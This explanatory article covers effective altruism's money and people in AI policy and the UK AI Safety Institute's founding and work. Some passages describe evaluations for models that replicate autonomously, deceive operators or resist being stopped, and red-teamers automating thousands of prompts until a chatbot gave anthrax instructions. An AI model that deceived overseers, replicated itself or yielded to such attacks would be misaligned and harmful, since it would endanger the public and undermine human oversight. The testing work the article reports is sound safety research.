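# Effective altruism's influence on frontier AI laws and government AI safety institutes

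## Effective altruism's money and people in AI policy, and how influence can be judged

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Preventing an AI catastrophe is one of its main causes, and people and organisations with ties to it have contributed to much of the public policy on advanced AI since 2023. They took part in founding the AI safety institutes of the United Kingdom and the United States. They also contributed to two California bills on the most capable AI models (SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which he signed a year later) and to the European Union's rules for general-purpose models. People disagree sharply about how much they changed. The White House now attacks the movement by name, yet many of the legislators and scientists who wanted the same rules never had any connection to it.

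The label "EA-linked" covers ties of very different strength. It can describe someone who identifies as an effective altruist, someone who works for a group that depends on money from an EA funder, or someone who runs an organisation that once took a grant. The label is informative only if the writer specifies the tie.

### How the movement came to AI

In 1972 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer observed that reasonable people would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child. He argued that they should also give up larger comforts to save lives in foreign countries, because distance should not matter. Two organisations put the idea into practice, according to an AFP explainer in The Standard. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby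 Ord started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income.

Effective altruism focused first on malaria and poverty. Its move into AI depended on two further ideas. One was longtermism, the view that people who will live in future centuries matter too, so anything that could end human history outweighs almost every other problem. The other was a rule for choosing causes. Cari Tuna, who is the movement's largest donor with her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, described it in Forbes India's *Change agents*. She looks for problems that are important, that few others work on, and on which a donor can make progress. The second criterion favours unusual causes. The movement's introductory essay, *What is effective altruism?*, concedes that its causes often look obscure or exaggerated, and explains that neglected issues are almost by definition unconventional.

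Even a small reduction in the probability of a catastrophe can have a large expected benefit. Suppose a research programme lowers by one in a thousand the chance of an event that would kill all eight billion people alive. Its expected benefit is 8 billion × 0.001, or eight million lives, even though the programme will most likely make no difference. Alexander Berger, who runs Tuna and Moskovitz's grant-making organisation, used similar reasoning when he told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the outcome was so large that it justified the attention despite its low probability.

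The weak point is the 0.001, which nobody has measured. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that an extinction happens once or never, so donors have no past cases from which to learn whether their grants work. Donors rely instead on indirect indicators, and their choice depends on what they already believe about AI.

Those beliefs came largely from outside the movement. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, then redirected it in 2005 to study the dangers. A community of "rationalists" grew up around his writings, and Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute studied the subject at Oxford. Both institutes expected AI to improve suddenly and thought it extremely hard to make safe. Campos and Schiff write that the people from effective altruism who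 became prominent around 2015 and 2016, among them Karnofsky and the AI researcher Dario Amodei, were less pessimistic on both counts and expected gradual progress. This matters for policy because tests and reporting duties make much more sense to someone who expects a series of ever stronger models than to someone who expects a single leap.

Effective altruism has no leader and no common programme. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of members leaned left, about 69 percent were men, and the average age was 32. Global health dominated the movement's early surveys. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes that have risen steadily in priority since then, although at least half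 of respondents in 2024 still wanted significant resources for every cause listed.

### The funders

Most of effective altruism's money in AI policy comes from Tuna and Moskovitz. Their grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 as it began to draw in other donors. Karnofsky built up its AI programme from 2016, and Campos and Schiff put its total grants in the field at $330 million by 2023. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and projects over $1 billion for 2026, including $352 million committed in August.

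Critics and admirers both quote the largest of these numbers, the 2026 figure, even when discussing a law from 2023 or 2024. This is a mistake, because that figure can only help explain what happens from now on. The money that could have affected the earlier laws was the $330 million that had built up over seven years, plus whatever Open Philanthropy added in the months before each decision.

The figures also don't isolate policy spending. The yearly totals cover "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", and Coefficient Giving runs its policy work in Washington separately. Campos and Schiff describe a rapid increase in Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance around 2023, and Forbes India lists policy advocacy and lobbying among the things the couple's money supports. But outsiders can't add up the policy spending with confidence, partly because of how grants are labeled. For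 example, Open Philanthropy filed a two-year, $400,000 grant to the Effective Institutions Project for fundraising, advising, research and outreach on AI governance under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". A search for AI policy grants alone would miss it, and the record doesn't say whom the group meant to reach. Some of Coefficient Giving's grants are not public at all, so the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a post on the movement's online forum, leaves them out of its count.

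Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, objects that the movement is about more than AI. He told AFP that global health has received much more money than AI for many years (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, Khaleej Times, 2026). That is a fair description of the past, but it may no longer be true of the biggest funder. Berger expected Coefficient Giving to give away about $2 billion in 2026, and the AI commitments alone would make up half of that.

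Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the second donor whose name recurs. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which plans to grant $20 million to $40 million, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $50 million in 2025. Its own account, *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, lists US policy advocacy among the areas it supported. These published totals also combine policy and research funding.

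The third large source of money, the FTX Future Fund, lasted less than a year. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then the movement's most famous donor, opened it early in 2022, and it closed when the exchange collapsed that November. A US court sentenced him in 2024 to 25 years in prison for fraud. Some of the money had reached groups that still work on AI before the fund closed. Longview received $17.9 million, according to *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile investigation of the movement by The Stanford Review, a student newspaper. The fund closed before any of the laws or institutes existed, so its direct part in them is small, but the damage to the movement's reputation outlasted the fund.

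### The groups that received the money

The Center for AI Safety is a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco. Its link to effective altruism is funding from Open Philanthropy. The public knows it mainly for its one-sentence 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside Bostrom's institute at Oxford and is now independent. It researches how to govern AI and trains people who go on to work in the field. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* reproduces the text of two Open Philanthropy grants to GovAI totaling $2,995,207. The grants were for "general support", which means GovAI could decide how to spend the money.

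Sneha Revanur founded Encode outside effective altruism in 2020, while still at school, to campaign against biased algorithms. That is a concern of the AI ethics movement, which has often been at odds with people who worry about extinction. The Stanford Review counts Encode as part of the EA network because the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute support it. The grants do connect Encode to its funders, but they are not evidence that it took its views from them.

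The Future of Life Institute is the hardest to classify. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, founded it with Tallinn and others, and in 2023 it published the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Tuna and Moskovitz gave it $1 million a decade ago, and Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015. Vitalik Buterin, who created Ethereum, gave far more in 2021, in cryptocurrency that the institute valued at about $665 million.

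Estimates of EA funding for AI risk depend heavily on whether they include Buterin's $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who opposes what she calls AI doom, holds that a few EA donors have put more than $1 billion into AI risk, a figure that Fortune (2025) reported along with the names of Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. Her earlier tallies were $500 million and $883 million. In a post preserved in *Test Information Space*, a collection of bookmarks, she explained that they had left out the gift, and raised them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The gift makes up more than half of the lower total, and anyone who does not regard Buterin as an EA donor would return to her earlier tallies. The $665 million is also the amount the institute received, which differs considerably from what it spent on influencing laws.

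### Anthropic and the question of membership

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took positions on several of the laws. How much influence effective altruism appears to have had on them depends very much on whether the company counts as part of the movement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he is not part of effective altruism. His sister Daniela, the company's president, has also distanced herself from it.

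Anthropic nonetheless has many ties to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and was once Dario's roommate. Ben Mann, another co-founder, wrote a 2019 blog post titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Dario Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark signed the Giving What We Can pledge. It also reports that nearly 30 employees registered for one EA conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.) The early investors came from the same circle. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that Tallinn led the $124 million round of May 2021. Moskovitz took part in that round, and Bankman-Fried also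 invested in the company. Moskovitz's stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. He and Tuna had moved it into a non-profit vehicle earlier that year to dispel any impression of a conflict of interest.

People need not call themselves effective altruists because their friends and investors do. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to prefer some rules over others, so its support for a bill does not by itself show whether it acted from conviction or self-interest. But rejecting the label does not end the company's connection to the movement, and future money may strengthen it. All seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity, and the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Charities close to the movement expect to receive a good part of that money.

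### Routes of influence

Grants are the most visible route to influence but the furthest from any law. They pay for salaries and studies, and someone must then take the results to people in power.

Placing people in government is a more direct way to influence policy. Berger told Smith that philanthropy should pay for expertise before governments are ready to regulate, because regulators could later hire people with that expertise. Longview describes its support for "talent pipelines" that build government capacity in similar terms, and fellowships in Washington have worked the same way. Officials with this background can make decisions as well as recommend them, but they answer to a minister or department head who may want something different.

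Drafting leaves the best evidence of influence. In California, an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill and supply its wording, which a researcher can later compare with the statute. The influence of expert advice is harder to trace. Such advice ranges from replying to a public consultation to sitting on a working group, where an adviser may be one of hundreds, most of whom want something different.

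Public letters work by drawing attention to an issue. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in AI development and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk both led to prolonged news coverage. They carried weight because people outside the movement signed them, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the largest AI companies. Such letters can make a subject respectable for politicians without determining any of a law's provisions.

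Campaign money is the newest route. US tax law bars charities from supporting candidates, so it comes from companies, individuals and political committees. By Molly White's count, a committee backed by Anthropic through the Public First network spent about $3.5 million in a 2026 New York congressional primary to support Alex Bores, who had made technology regulation part of his platform. A rival committee with money from OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $6.3 million against him.

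### What the policies regulate

The laws usually decide which models they cover by setting a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations in training above which duties apply. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations and California's is 10^26. A common estimate of a model's training compute is six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU's threshold and far below California's. Developers can work this out before training begins. However, the threshold is a rough guide to danger, because better methods produce equally capable models with less computation.

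A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before its release. Testers may check whether the model can break into a computer network, or whether a user can get it to help with a biological weapon despite its safeguards. They need the developer's cooperation. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer can withhold a model or leave little time for testing, while a statute can compel access.

Preemption is when Congress passes a law that displaces state laws on the same matter. The federal law can set a national standard in their place or remove them without a replacement. Supporters of the state AI laws most fear removal without a replacement.

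### Three questions for judging influence

Three questions help in judging influence. The first is who wrote the text or made the decision. The public record often contains the answer, because bills have authors and ministers or presidents set up institutes. The second is what survived into the final text or institution, since a group may write most of a first draft and find little of it left after the committees have finished. The third is who else would have done it, which is the hardest to answer because it concerns something that did not happen. Evidence can still come from earlier proposals by people with no ties to the movement, similar rules in places where it had little presence, or other motives that the decision-makers had at the time.

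An invented case shows why a grant record is not enough to answer any of them. Suppose a foundation gives a think tank $500,000 for work on AI policy. The think tank hires an analyst, who meets a senator's aide four times, and a year later the senator's bill requires AI developers to report serious accidents. But the aide had copied that requirement from aviation law before she met the analyst, who spent all four meetings asking for a licensing scheme that the committee struck out. The grant record would be the same if the analyst had written the requirement herself, because it shows only that the foundation's money gave an analyst access to the aide.

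Effective altruists are used to this problem from judging their own giving. Campos and Schiff illustrate it with a researcher, Alice, whose grant has little impact if ten other teams are pursuing the same line and would have found her results anyway. They also report a long dispute over the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave to OpenAI in 2017. Critics within the AI safety community say that the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up a dangerous technology. Its defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere or raised it slightly earlier, and that the grant may at least have bought a say in how the company treated safety. The reply is a plausible reason to assign the movement less blame for OpenAI, but the same reasoning reduces the credit it can claim for a safety law, since other advocates might have pushed for the law anyway.

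## How the UK AI Safety Institute was founded

In November 2023 the British government opened the first state-backed institute for testing advanced AI. It began that spring as a taskforce that ministers hoped would help the economy, and its focus shifted to safety within about three months. People with ties to effective altruism seem to have had little to do with the original plan. They played a larger part in the warnings that preceded the shift to safety, and the largest part in the testing work that followed.

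### A taskforce for growth

Ministers announced the taskforce on 13 March 2023 in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of Britain's foreign and security strategy. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than four months earlier. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, which attracted enormous attention. Its signatories, including Musk and Bengio, asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The government had announced the taskforce nine days before the letter, so the letter cannot have prompted it.

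In April, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times titled "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He warned that a few companies were racing with too little oversight towards a system that could develop on its own and transform the world around it. Hogarth was an early investor in one of those companies, Anthropic. He had also founded the start-up Songkick and had co-written the State of AI report, an annual survey of the field, since 2018.

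On 24 April ministers put an initial £100 million into what they now called the Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a large system, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* promised "sovereign" national capabilities, better public services and faster growth. It cited research suggesting that widespread use of such models could triple national productivity growth. The taskforce was to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months.

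The plan already included safety. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop, but she valued them largely because people would not adopt a technology they distrusted. Pieters (2023) shared the news on the effective altruism movement's online forum the next day, in a post titled *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, and commented that the main motive appeared to be economic growth. That is a fair reading of the announcement, and it comes from a forum whose users had good reason to look for signs of a safety project.

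### The turn to safety

The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street on 24 May. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the meeting, based on accounts from two people with knowledge of it. After a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks and asking why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to an AI safety summit he was planning for November and persuaded each of them to let the government test new models before release.

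The dates in TIME's account do not quite fit. The declaration was the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, and the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is dated 30 May, six days after the meeting. The executives may have signed early and Sunak's staff may have seen the text before it was published, or TIME's sources may have conflated two conversations. Either way, Sunak and the executives had already discussed existential threats, along with disinformation and national security, according to the joint statement they issued after the meeting, which press reports quoted on 24 May.

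When IT Brew (2023) reported on the Center's statement, more than 350 people had signed it, including all three of Sunak's visitors and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Yann LeCun, who shared that award with them and led AI research at Meta, did not sign. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) presented the statement as a second warning, two months after the pause letter. The pause letter had asked companies to stop their most valuable work, while the Center's single sentence proposed no policy. This made it much easier for the heads of those companies to sign, and left politicians free to decide what treating extinction risk as a priority would mean.

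On 12 June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak told a technology conference in London that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of extreme risks, and that for Britain, leading on AI therefore meant leading on AI safety. He announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models.

Nobody had settled what that phrase meant. According to TIME, officials first asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a neural network and the companies' most valuable property. The companies refused. Officials dropped the request once they saw they could run their tests through a chat interface, and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. They still worried that company staff might watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. The companies agreed to keep no logs of the government's tests, and the testers agreed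 not to type classified information into the models.

Six days after the speech, the government made Hogarth chair of the taskforce. In the announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers presented him as an investor and an expert and did not mention his essay. They also said the £100 million would first fund safety research in time for the summit. Eight weeks earlier, they had promised to spend it on infrastructure and public services.

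Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor, wrote at the time on Inforrm, a media law blog, that claims of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Sunak, who had a reputation for being friendly to technology companies.

### The people and groups that Hogarth brought in

When Hogarth arrived at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), it had one researcher with experience of frontier models, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had interrupted his doctorate to advise Donelan. The body Hogarth led took the name Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, and in its first progress report (2023) he described how he had built a team around Rajkumar in 11 weeks. He measured progress by his researchers' combined years of work on frontier AI, which had risen from three to 50 and reached 150 by the end of October.

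The report also named seven members of an advisory board. Three were national security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The fourth was Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The other three were Bengio, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who was the board's vice-chair and Sunak's joint representative for the summit.

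Christiano had the clearest ties to effective altruism. He had written in support of its ideas and had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. He had also run a team at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, and he later took a post at the US institute. Bengio's connection was a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy to Mila, the research institute he founded in Montreal. Published criticism of Clifford and Hogarth concerned their business links. It identified no tie between Clifford and the movement, and Hogarth's only identified link was his investment in Anthropic, a company with many ties to effective altruism.

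Among the researchers, David Krueger of Cambridge had the most EA money behind his work. The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, listed grants totaling $2.34 million, including $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy and $880,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The rest came from two smaller EA funds. He had also mentored people for 80,000 Hours, an EA careers service. Krueger's role was to help plan the taskforce's research before the summit, but its research director was Yarin Gal, a machine learning professor at Oxford.

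Other recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy had funded the last three. In October Jade Leung arrived from OpenAI, where she had led work on governing highly capable AI. She had earlier worked at GovAI, which Open Philanthropy supports. She became the institute's chief technology officer. Hogarth announced Leung's arrival together with that of Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI who had led Twitter's team on machine learning ethics.

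The taskforce began with four partner organisations. ARC Evals, then part of Christiano's ARC and now an independent group called METR, had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. The Center for AI Safety was to help the taskforce reach other scientists. The Collective Intelligence Project, which looks for ways to give the public a say over new technology, lent its two founders to design tests of AI's social effects. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, would study how AI might help hackers.

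That September, Politico reported that three of the four organizations had donors from effective altruism. Those three are presumably the non-profits, since the fourth, Trail of Bits, is a company that sells its services. The ties matter most for ARC Evals and the Center for AI Safety, because the movement's donors wanted to fund work on catastrophic risk like theirs. The Collective Intelligence Project works on public participation, which has much less to do with extinction, so a shared donor is weak evidence of what its founders would advise.

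By the end of October there were 11 partners. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for sharing data and models securely, listed them when it joined. Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, came from the same safety community as ARC Evals. But the list also included the British AI firms Faculty and Advai, the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific and the think tank RAND.

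A shortage of independent experts could also explain this pattern, without favouritism. The government wanted people who could test the most advanced models and who did not work for the companies that made them. There were few such people in 2023, and EA donors had been paying many of them for years, which is the kind of early investment in expertise that Berger recommends. If Hogarth had few alternatives to ARC Evals, the donors did not need to lobby for it in London.

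### The complaints of autumn 2023

Two days before the summit, The Citizens published its findings about the taskforce in the Byline Times article *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. The article and The Citizens' longer report come from the same investigation, so they are not independent complaints. The Citizens alleged financial conflicts of interest and influence by effective altruism, and its evidence for the conflicts of interest is often stronger.

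The complaint about Clifford concerned money from the industry. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in people who want to start technology companies. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, invested in it in 2017 and again in a £130 million funding round in 2022. Clifford had taken a sabbatical from Entrepreneur First, but he was helping to design the oversight of a company whose chief executive had invested in his business. The complaint about Bengio was similar, because Google had given his research institute, Mila, $10 million in three instalments since 2016.

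Christiano's position was the most awkward, because he sat on the advisory board of a body that had chosen his own organisation, ARC, as a partner. By 2023 ARC's advisers included Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI. At the time of that grant, Christiano worked for OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a home with Karnofsky. The Citizens asked DSIT whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but got no answer. The Citizens did not show that he had recommended ARC to the taskforce or profited from its selection. Still, a government should explain this sort of conflict in public.

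DSIT did not reply to the investigators' request for comment. It had said publicly that its normal conflict-of-interest policy covered every appointment, and that Hogarth had agreed on his appointment to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. He told The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that selling his Anthropic stake had been an "expensive" choice. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $900 billion, so it is hard to argue that he took the job to protect his investment.

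Sunak's later career has added to the suspicion. In September 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025) covered his request to become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic. He had left office more than a year earlier, so the job is weak evidence about his motives in 2023, but critics can now point out that he went on to work for a company that his institute tests.

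The Citizens also made a broader charge, that large technology companies and effective altruists had together led the government to focus on a distant apocalypse rather than on harms people were already suffering, such as biased algorithms, disinformation and monopoly. It argued that the companies would benefit because talk of future dangers drew attention from their present conduct and could justify rules that kept out smaller rivals.

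The taskforce's choice of subject supports part of this charge. Hogarth said he renamed the body because of the risks of frontier systems, but less advanced systems can also discriminate against job applicants. Chowdhury, the team's best-known specialist in present harms, had left by February 2024. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, wrote that she left partly to continue her other projects. He announced at the same time that Krueger, a prominent figure on the other side of the argument, was leaving to return to academic work and advocacy.

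Concern about extinction did not crowd out everything else. The Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023) set out summit demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The UK government's founding document for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed biased outputs, discrimination, privacy and effects on democracy among the things the institute would test. Donelan wrote in the foreword that some risks already harmed people, and that the existence of others was "more contentious". The government dropped bias from the institute's remit only in February 2025, when Fortune (2025) pointed out that Sunak had originally asked the institute to study such social questions.

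When ministers announced the £100 million in April, they planned to spend it on AI infrastructure and public services, not on research into bias or disinformation, so the safety work directly displaced industrial policy. Critics could reply that the political attention given to safety might otherwise have gone to present harms, which is plausible but much harder to check.

### Bletchley and the institute

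Sunak announced on 26 October that he would turn the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The summit followed on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. Shortly before it, the government published a paper on AI risks that contained previously classified information, and the taskforce opened the summit with its demonstrations. Hogarth, who was not a neutral judge, credited this approach with much of what the summit achieved.

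Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the EU. They agreed that AI posed significant risks and that they would continue to cooperate. Nine AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing new models before and after release. The participating countries also commissioned a report on the state of AI safety science, chaired by Bengio, with the new institute as its secretariat. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, called the progress limited but meaningful and noted that Sunak had given few details about the companies' promise of early access.

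The institute opened on the second day with Hogarth as its chair. Its mission was to make it less likely that sudden progress in AI would catch Britain, or the rest of the world, unprepared. It would test advanced systems, do its own safety research and share information with other governments, companies and the public. It would not regulate, certify any system as safe or decide whether a company could release a model, and it had no legal power to make companies hand over their models.

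### How much effective altruism contributed

Sunak and Donelan decided to create the institute. TIME's profile of Clifford credits him with helping to design the taskforce in the spring of 2023 and with leading the negotiations at the summit. Clifford gave much of the credit to Rajkumar. When Rajkumar left in August 2024, he wrote that he had spent two years in the civil service creating the institute and the summit (UKTN, 2024). Hogarth dated Rajkumar's arrival at DSIT to April 2023, which would make it sixteen months. Even if he started then, he was at work before the extinction statement appeared and before Hogarth was appointed. The people with documented ties to effective altruism advised, did research and supplied tests, but they did not have the authority to make the decisions.

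Their contribution is clearest in what the institute set out to test. ARC Evals had measured what it called "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and cope with attempts to stop it. Hogarth described this work in September. In November, the founding document's signs of a loss of control included a system's ability to deceive its operators, replicate autonomously and adapt to human attempts to intervene. By the following February, the institute's test plans included replication, deception and the creation of more powerful AI models.

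The institute tests for risks from cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which a security agency asked to study AI would probably have studied first anyway. GCHQ is much less likely to have thought of self-replicating models unprompted. The effective altruism movement and the researchers it funded had long worried about loss of control, and Hogarth's partners already had methods for studying it. The British government did not adopt the bolder demands of 2023, such as pausing AI development, requiring licences for powerful models or giving someone the authority to stop a release.

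Whether Britain would have built such an institute without effective altruism depends on why Sunak changed course. The release of ChatGPT, which Donelan later called a "Sputnik moment", explains why his government was interested in AI at all. But every government saw ChatGPT, and few responded by building a laboratory to test later models. Britain's own first response, in April, was to seek growth.

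Sunak's wish for a British role in AI explains more. His ministers wanted the country to be a "science and technology superpower" by 2030, but DeepMind, which Google owned, was the only British company that could compete with the leading American laboratories. A medium-sized country could still lead in safety, which gave Sunak a reason to host a summit and found an institute once he took the risks seriously. Yet the April plan would also have served his ambition, so ambition alone cannot explain the move from growth to safety.

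The government modelled its AI taskforce on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce. In 2020 it had put Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, in charge of buying vaccines and had let her team work much faster than a normal department. For AI, ministers appointed another investor, who reported directly to the prime minister and had similar freedom to act. They also chose officials who had worked that way before, such as the AI taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, who had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. But ministers had adopted this model in April, when the taskforce's purpose was still economic, and the model could have served either an economic aim or a safety one.

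The companies' own warnings are the best-documented cause of the change. The New York Times traces the institute's origin to the Downing Street meeting with the three executives. Sunak recalled them saying at the meeting that AI was advancing at a pace that surprised even them, with profound consequences for government, jobs and national security. Hassabis also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). The companies then gave the institute access, without which it could have tested very little.

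This explanation partly involves effective altruism. Open Philanthropy helped to fund the organisation that wrote the extinction statement, and if TIME's sources are right, Sunak himself raised that statement at the meeting. Anthropic had its own ties to the movement, and the movement's donors and researchers had spent a decade making the subject respectable enough for a chief executive to discuss with a prime minister. But Hinton and Bengio had reached their own conclusions about the danger, and Hassabis and Altman had talked about it for years. Even without the movement, Sunak would very probably have heard the warning in 2023, though perhaps a few months later and in vaguer terms.

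The reasons ministers gave for the institute did not depend on the movement's beliefs either. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee that companies' safety research had no common standard, that only governments could run tests involving national secrets, and that officials could not make good policy for a technology they did not understand. Someone who thought extinction was a fantasy could accept all of these reasons, as LeCun did. He had declined to sign the Center for AI Safety's statement, but he welcomed the institute because he hoped it would bring "hard data to a field that is currently rife with wild speculations".

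Even without effective altruism, Britain would have set up some body for advanced AI, since ministers had announced one before the year's warnings began. That body would probably have come to test AI for safety too, because the companies, the security services and several leading scientists all had reasons to want it. But without the researchers whom EA donors had supported, it would have started later or relied more on people from the companies it was supposed to check, and it might well have left loss of control out of its first tests.

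## What the UK institute has done since 2023

Ministers renamed the UK institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It has become one of the best-funded public bodies of its kind, and developers fix faults its researchers find. But it still has no legal power over developers and depends on their permission.

### How a test works

A pre-deployment evaluation begins when a developer gives the institute access to a model. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August 2026 that only the United States had similar access, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. Companies get skilled testing in return. Some told the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, that they worked with the UK institute because it did the best work. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024) calls this evidence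 anecdotal and does not name the companies.

The institute's researchers then measure the model's abilities and try to defeat its safeguards. Satariano and Mozur of The New York Times watched four of them try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, the researchers ran a program that sent it thousands of prompts, and it eventually complied. The same team took about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then the latest version of ChatGPT.

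When researchers find a fault, they tell the developer. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks the safeguards, told the reporters that the companies try to fix the problem and then report back. The institute may also publish some of its results. If a company released the model with the fault still in it, the institute could only object.

### Money, staff and published work

The AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. Its budget is almost six times that of its American counterpart, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, up from about 30 in May 2024, as well as policy and operations staff.

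The institute's most widely usable product is probably Inspect, a free software framework for testing language models, released in April 2024. Inspect gives a model a task, lets it use tools or hold a long conversation, and can have a second model grade the result. Universities and other governments can use it to run the same tests without building their own testing software. The institute later added dozens of ready-made tests. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, draws on two years of evaluations to describe how quickly models are improving.

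The AI Security Institute also funds outside research. Its record of its work lists 20 grants in April 2025 for making society more resilient to AI, from a scheme that offered up to £200,000 each. The Alignment Project, a larger programme for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, announced its first 60 grants in February 2026, when new partners brought its total funding to £27 million. The British state now funds part of a cause that EA donors had long funded, though the sum is small compared with what Coefficient Giving now commits to AI in a year.

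### The cyber tests of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in networks around the world. Satariano and Mozur report that the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The institute published its results six days after the announcement.

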